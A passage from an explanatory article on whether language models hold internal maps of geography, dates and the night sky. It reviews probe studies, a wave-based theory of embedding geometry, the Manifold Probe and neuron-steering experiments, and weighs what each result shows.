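$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{east}\\ \text{north}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a_1\\ a_2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}b_1&-b_2\\ b_2&b_1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\ v\end{pmatrix}$$

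The two a's shift the layout, and the two b's rotate and resize it. They move all the cities together, so they can't bring Boston closer to New York without bringing everything else closer too. With 50 cities, random layouts would fit the map with an average r² of 1/49, or 0.02. A linear probe with 4,096 weights could fit any positions for the same 50 cities exactly.

The correlations were 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal* (r² = 0.28), 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* (r² = 0.18) and 0.28 for the *New York Times* (r² = 0.08). All three are better than chance, but the maps are poor. For a single axis, the newspapers' best correlations were 0.61 with longitude and 0.44 with latitude, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the averaged drawings by 28 students in Memphis.

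Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might seem similar only because "Tennessee" follows both. Country features raise the same problem. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis by counting how often two city names occurred within five words of each other in a trillion-word corpus. The correlation was 0.32, so shared state names can't fully explain the result.

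Louwerse and Zwaan point out that the method can't distinguish north from south or east from west. A mirror image of the United States has the same distances between cities. Somebody who knows the real map has to choose the orientation, but that choice adds no information about the distances between cities.

### Why the layout consists of waves

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain where such layouts come from. They start from how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. They assume that when both words are years, this depends only on the time between them, so 1850 and 1860 would be as strongly associated as 1950 and 1960. For places, they assume it depends only on distance on the map.

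Word-embedding methods approximately compress a table of these associations into a short vector for each word. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that the vectors' principal components are the table's leading eigenvectors. If the table depends only on distance, those eigenvectors are waves. On a circle, such as the months of the year, they are sines and cosines that fit a whole number of times into the year. On a timeline with two ends, the waves are adjusted slightly at the ends. If the association falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by σ, a wave with frequency k has amplitude

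$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

so the slowest waves are the strongest components.

A linear probe can build a timeline by adding these waves up. Let x run from −1 for the earliest year to 1 for the latest. If associations fade slowly compared with the length of the timeline, the first component approaches sin(πx/2), which rises steadily from one end to the other. The share of the variance of x that this one wave predicts is

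$$R^2=\frac{\left(\int_{-1}^{1}x\sin\frac{\pi x}{2}\,dx\right)^2}{\int_{-1}^{1}x^2\,dx\;\int_{-1}^{1}\sin^2\frac{\pi x}{2}\,dx}=\frac{(8/\pi^2)^2}{\tfrac23\cdot 1}=\frac{96}{\pi^4}\approx 0.986$$

The table applies this to the years 1700 to 2020. The second and fourth components are symmetric about the middle of the timeline, so they don't help predict the year.

| Components used | R² | Typical error (years) | Error for 1700 and 2020 (years) |
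|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 11 | 30 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.998 | 4 | 16 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.999 | 2 | 11 |

In this ideal case, the dates contribute almost nothing to the result. Word counts produce the wave, and the probe adds only one weight and a constant. The other components stretch the timeline at its ends, where the first wave flattens out. This could partly explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes got the order of places and dates roughly right with few components but needed many more for a high R².

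The single wave works less well if associations fade quickly. In the limit, the first component becomes sin(πx), which returns to zero at both ends and has an R² of only 0.61.

For a probe that uses the r strongest components, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error falls at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$, where D is the number of dimensions of the concept. At that rate, halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. The proof covers concepts that wrap around, where the target jumps from one end of its scale to the other, as longitude does in the Pacific. Approximating a jump closely takes many waves, so the error falls faster for the timeline in the table, which has no jump.

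The theory also shows how a map differs from a list of countries. If every country had its own independent feature, all equally strong, any two countries would be equally similar. No component would be stronger than another, and the first few would have no relation to latitude. If neighboring countries shared features, similarity would fall with distance and the leading components would be waves over the map. In this theory, many overlapping regional features are therefore nearly the same thing as a smooth map, and both have a geometry of their own that independent country features lack.

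### Testing the theory

Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and compared them with the predictions. The vectors for years followed the predicted curves, with kinks around the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that the years near them aren't interchangeable with other years. For the years 1900 to 2020, a probe's training error fell at about the predicted rate as it used more components.

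For geography, the researchers computed the waves that the 48 contiguous US states should produce if association depended only on the distance between the states' centers. They then plotted the leading components of the word embeddings, the output of a text-embedding model called EmbeddingGemma, and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. All the plotted components varied slowly across the country, much as the theory predicts. However, the researchers made this comparison and chose the theory's two parameters by eye. A method without labels also finds whatever varies most, which isn't always geography. In Gemma 2, the strongest component separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest, so the researchers left it out.

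The layouts don't depend on the names occurring together. When Karkada and colleagues erased all information about which months occur together, the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are more common at certain times of year. In a separate test, the months' associations with just ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order. They argue that the same holds for geography, though they tested only months. If so, a model could place two towns near each other without ever seeing them in the same text.

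All this applies most directly to word embeddings, and the evidence for a map without labels in large language models is more mixed. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations of cities in each of 100 countries, using the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, and checked whether countries that are close on the globe have similar activations. Kendall's rank correlation was about 0.2. This means that when one country is closer than another to, say, France, its activation is also closer about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. But this comparison counts every difference between activations, including those unrelated to location. A good map that took up a small share of the activation could produce the same weak correlation, and finding it would require labels.

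### A map of the night sky

The clearest case in large models concerns stars. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and saved the activation at the last token. They kept only the eight strongest principal components, computed without using the objects' positions, and fitted a linear probe to predict each object's position on a sphere from them.

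In six of the seven models, R² for left-out objects reached 0.65 to 0.85 at the best layers, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with a typical constellation radius of 10 to 15 degrees. This probe has little capacity to invent a map. By the earlier formula, its eight components can fit only about 4% (8/187) of the variance in random positions for 188 objects, and they can't give each of the 88 constellations its own direction. Most of the arrangement must therefore come from the language models. The same argument would apply to countries if a handful of components placed them equally well.

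The results depend a lot on the prompts, though. Berdnikov and Liokumovich chose questions about nearby objects because these gave better results than other kinds. With generic prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the eight strongest components predicted almost nothing, and even 32 components did much worse than eight did with the original prompts. A model that is about to name a neighbor of Orion probably has similar activations for all objects with the same neighbors, and many such local similarities together form a map. The geometry would then still come from the model, but it would come from answering a question about proximity and needn't be present whenever the model reads the word "Orion".

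In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the wave theory to spheres and reanalyze these activations. On a sphere, the counterparts of sines and cosines are spherical harmonics, which come in blocks of three, five, seven and so on. Using the three functions in the first block as coordinates gives an ordinary sphere. In five of the seven models, the components followed the predicted order, with the block of three first and the faster-varying blocks after it.

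Storan and colleagues also looked for the pattern in text. In four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens, counts of which objects are mentioned near each other gave a rough sphere. The predicted and observed directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for the language model. This result depends on labels, because they selected the four guides from 24 books by how well the counts matched the true positions. But it suggests that a model could learn a map of the sky from ordinary descriptions of which objects are near each other.

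### What the choice of target decides

Since a probe reports positions in whatever coordinates it was trained on, a good score doesn't establish the shape of the model's own map. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, reran the 2023 experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got the usual flat map. Then jacob_drori trained a probe on the same activations with three-dimensional targets:

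$$(\cos\text{lat}\cos\text{lon},\;\cos\text{lat}\sin\text{lon},\;\sin\text{lat})$$

The result was a globe on which the predicted positions of held-out places were an average of 535 miles from their true positions, measured in a straight line through the Earth. The post leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model had named the wrong country for them. Leaving them out probably improved the score.

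The post concludes that language models contain both an atlas and a globe. But if the activations held only country features, the probe could have produced either one, or a Mercator map, by storing two or three numbers for each country. The globe target avoids the jump in longitude in the Pacific, so Fiji and Samoa have nearby targets. A lower error for that reason would be due to the choice of targets, and not necessarily to how the model represents places.

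Comparing distances is a fairer way to choose between shapes. Berdnikov and Liokumovich measured squared distances between sky objects in the eight strongest components and tested which coordinates best explained them. A sphere and a flat chart differ most in how they treat right ascension, the sky's equivalent of longitude. Objects at 1 and 359 degrees are neighbors on a sphere but lie at opposite edges of a chart. When the test included both sets of coordinates, right ascension got a weight of zero or less, so the activations are arranged like a sphere. The true positions still enter this test, but only through a few weights shared by all pairs of objects.

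A newer method lets the data choose the target. The Manifold Probe, which Alexander Modell introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* in May 2026, learns a function f of the date or location together with the weights w that predict it from the activation a:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\;\sum_i\big(f(z_i)-w^\top a_i-b\big)^2+\lambda_w\|w\|^2+\lambda_f J(f)$$

Here z is the true date or location, and J penalizes functions that bend sharply. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, or the best solution would be to predict zero everywhere. The method first finds the function that is easiest to predict, then the next easiest that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. This probe searches for the functions of location that a linear readout predicts best, whereas an ordinary probe tests whether the readout can predict latitude.

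Modell applied the method to Llama-2-7B with the 2023 data on US places and on songs, films and books. For release dates, the best function was almost exactly the date itself, so the usual target was a good choice. For places, the best function scored higher than latitude or longitude, and three functions stood out from the rest and may be closer to the model's own coordinates. But when the 32 best functions were rotated to make each as concentrated as possible, many were large in a single state and small elsewhere, so the same 32 directions can be described as either a smooth map or a list of states.

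The Manifold Probe still needs the true date or location of every training example, and Modell estimates that the largest models might require tens of thousands of examples. The penalty on bending also favors functions that give nearby places similar values. If the activations held a separate feature for each state, the probe could combine these features into functions that vary smoothly across the country, because the labels identify which states are neighbors. The probe doesn't assume that the model uses latitude and longitude, but it also doesn't show that the geometry comes from the model. Assigning random positions to whole states and refitting the probe would directly test whether it does.

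### Does the model use the direction?

Geometry that comes from the model could still play no part in its predictions. To see whether the model uses the probe's direction, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. A neuron here is one unit inside a layer that reads the activation through one set of weights and adds to it through another. One of the neurons they found, number 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

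This evidence isn't fully independent of the probe, because the probe's labels determined which neurons to look at. But the neurons' weights came entirely from training to predict text. Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 such neurons, so selecting one takes fewer than 20 bits of information, far less than a table of country positions contains. Among that many unrelated directions, the strongest chance correlation with 31,000 dates would be only about 0.03. The neuron is therefore good evidence that the model itself orders works by date, at least roughly, although it could be responding to something that changes with time, such as musical style.

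To test whether the neuron affects predictions, Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts about a work that ended with "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at a range of values. The decade to which the model gave the highest probability changed with the neuron's value. They show this for one song, one film and one book, with nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

They also set neurons to zero and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten were about climate, and in seven of them the next token was part of a climate code such as "Aw", for tropical savanna. For another, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. Both neurons affect the model's predictions, but one looks like a feature for climate and the other like a feature for Europe, and neither has to be part of a map with continuous coordinates.

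Chen and colleagues trained probes for latitude and longitude on GPT-Neo, then adjusted a city's activation in small steps along the probes' directions until the predicted location was closer to the true one. To measure the effect, they trained a classifier to name the city's country from the last layer. Its accuracy rose when they moved activations toward the true location, fell when they moved them away, and didn't change when they added random noise. Moving Tokyo's activation toward the location of Buenos Aires raised the scores of South American countries and lowered those of Asian ones, but not by enough to change the answer.

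After "is located in the country of", 80 steps toward the true location raised the accuracy of the model's own next-word prediction by only 0.0018, while 80 steps away lowered it by 0.50, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best. That may be right, but the large drop is still weak evidence. Steps toward the target get smaller as the error shrinks, whereas steps away can continue indefinitely, and with a squared-error loss each one is larger than the last. Almost any change that pushes an activation far outside its normal range will ruin the prediction. The right comparison would be a random push of the same size, but they report a random control only for the classifier.

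Asking the model to name a country also doesn't distinguish a map from country features. If the probe's latitude direction were built from country features, moving Tokyo's activation toward Buenos Aires would strengthen the South American features and weaken the Asian ones, which would change the scores just as a map would. A better test would move a town's activation north within France and check whether the model's predictions about the town's climate or nearest city changed accordingly.

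Modell's experiment with dates comes closer to such a test. It added a vector for a target year to the activation of each of 1,400 song, film and book titles, and measured how likely the model was to give a release year within two years of the target. The interventions had some success across the range of targets, but their success varied a lot from year to year. The steering vectors all lie in a three-dimensional space, which has too few dimensions for a separate feature for each of 70 years or even each of seven decades. The model therefore seems to use something like a curved timeline.

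Steering worked best at layers 8 and 14 of 32 and had no effect from layer 20 on, although the date remained easy to decode in the later layers. By then, the model has presumably copied what it needs from the title to later tokens. A probe can therefore score highly at layer 24 by decoding information that the model no longer uses at that position.

The sky map's role is even less clear. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked models directly for celestial coordinates, the ones that reason before answering located most stars, nebulae and galaxies to within one degree. A map with errors of 12 degrees or more can't be the only source of those answers. One of these models, gpt-oss-120b, had hardly any trace of the sphere in its activations.
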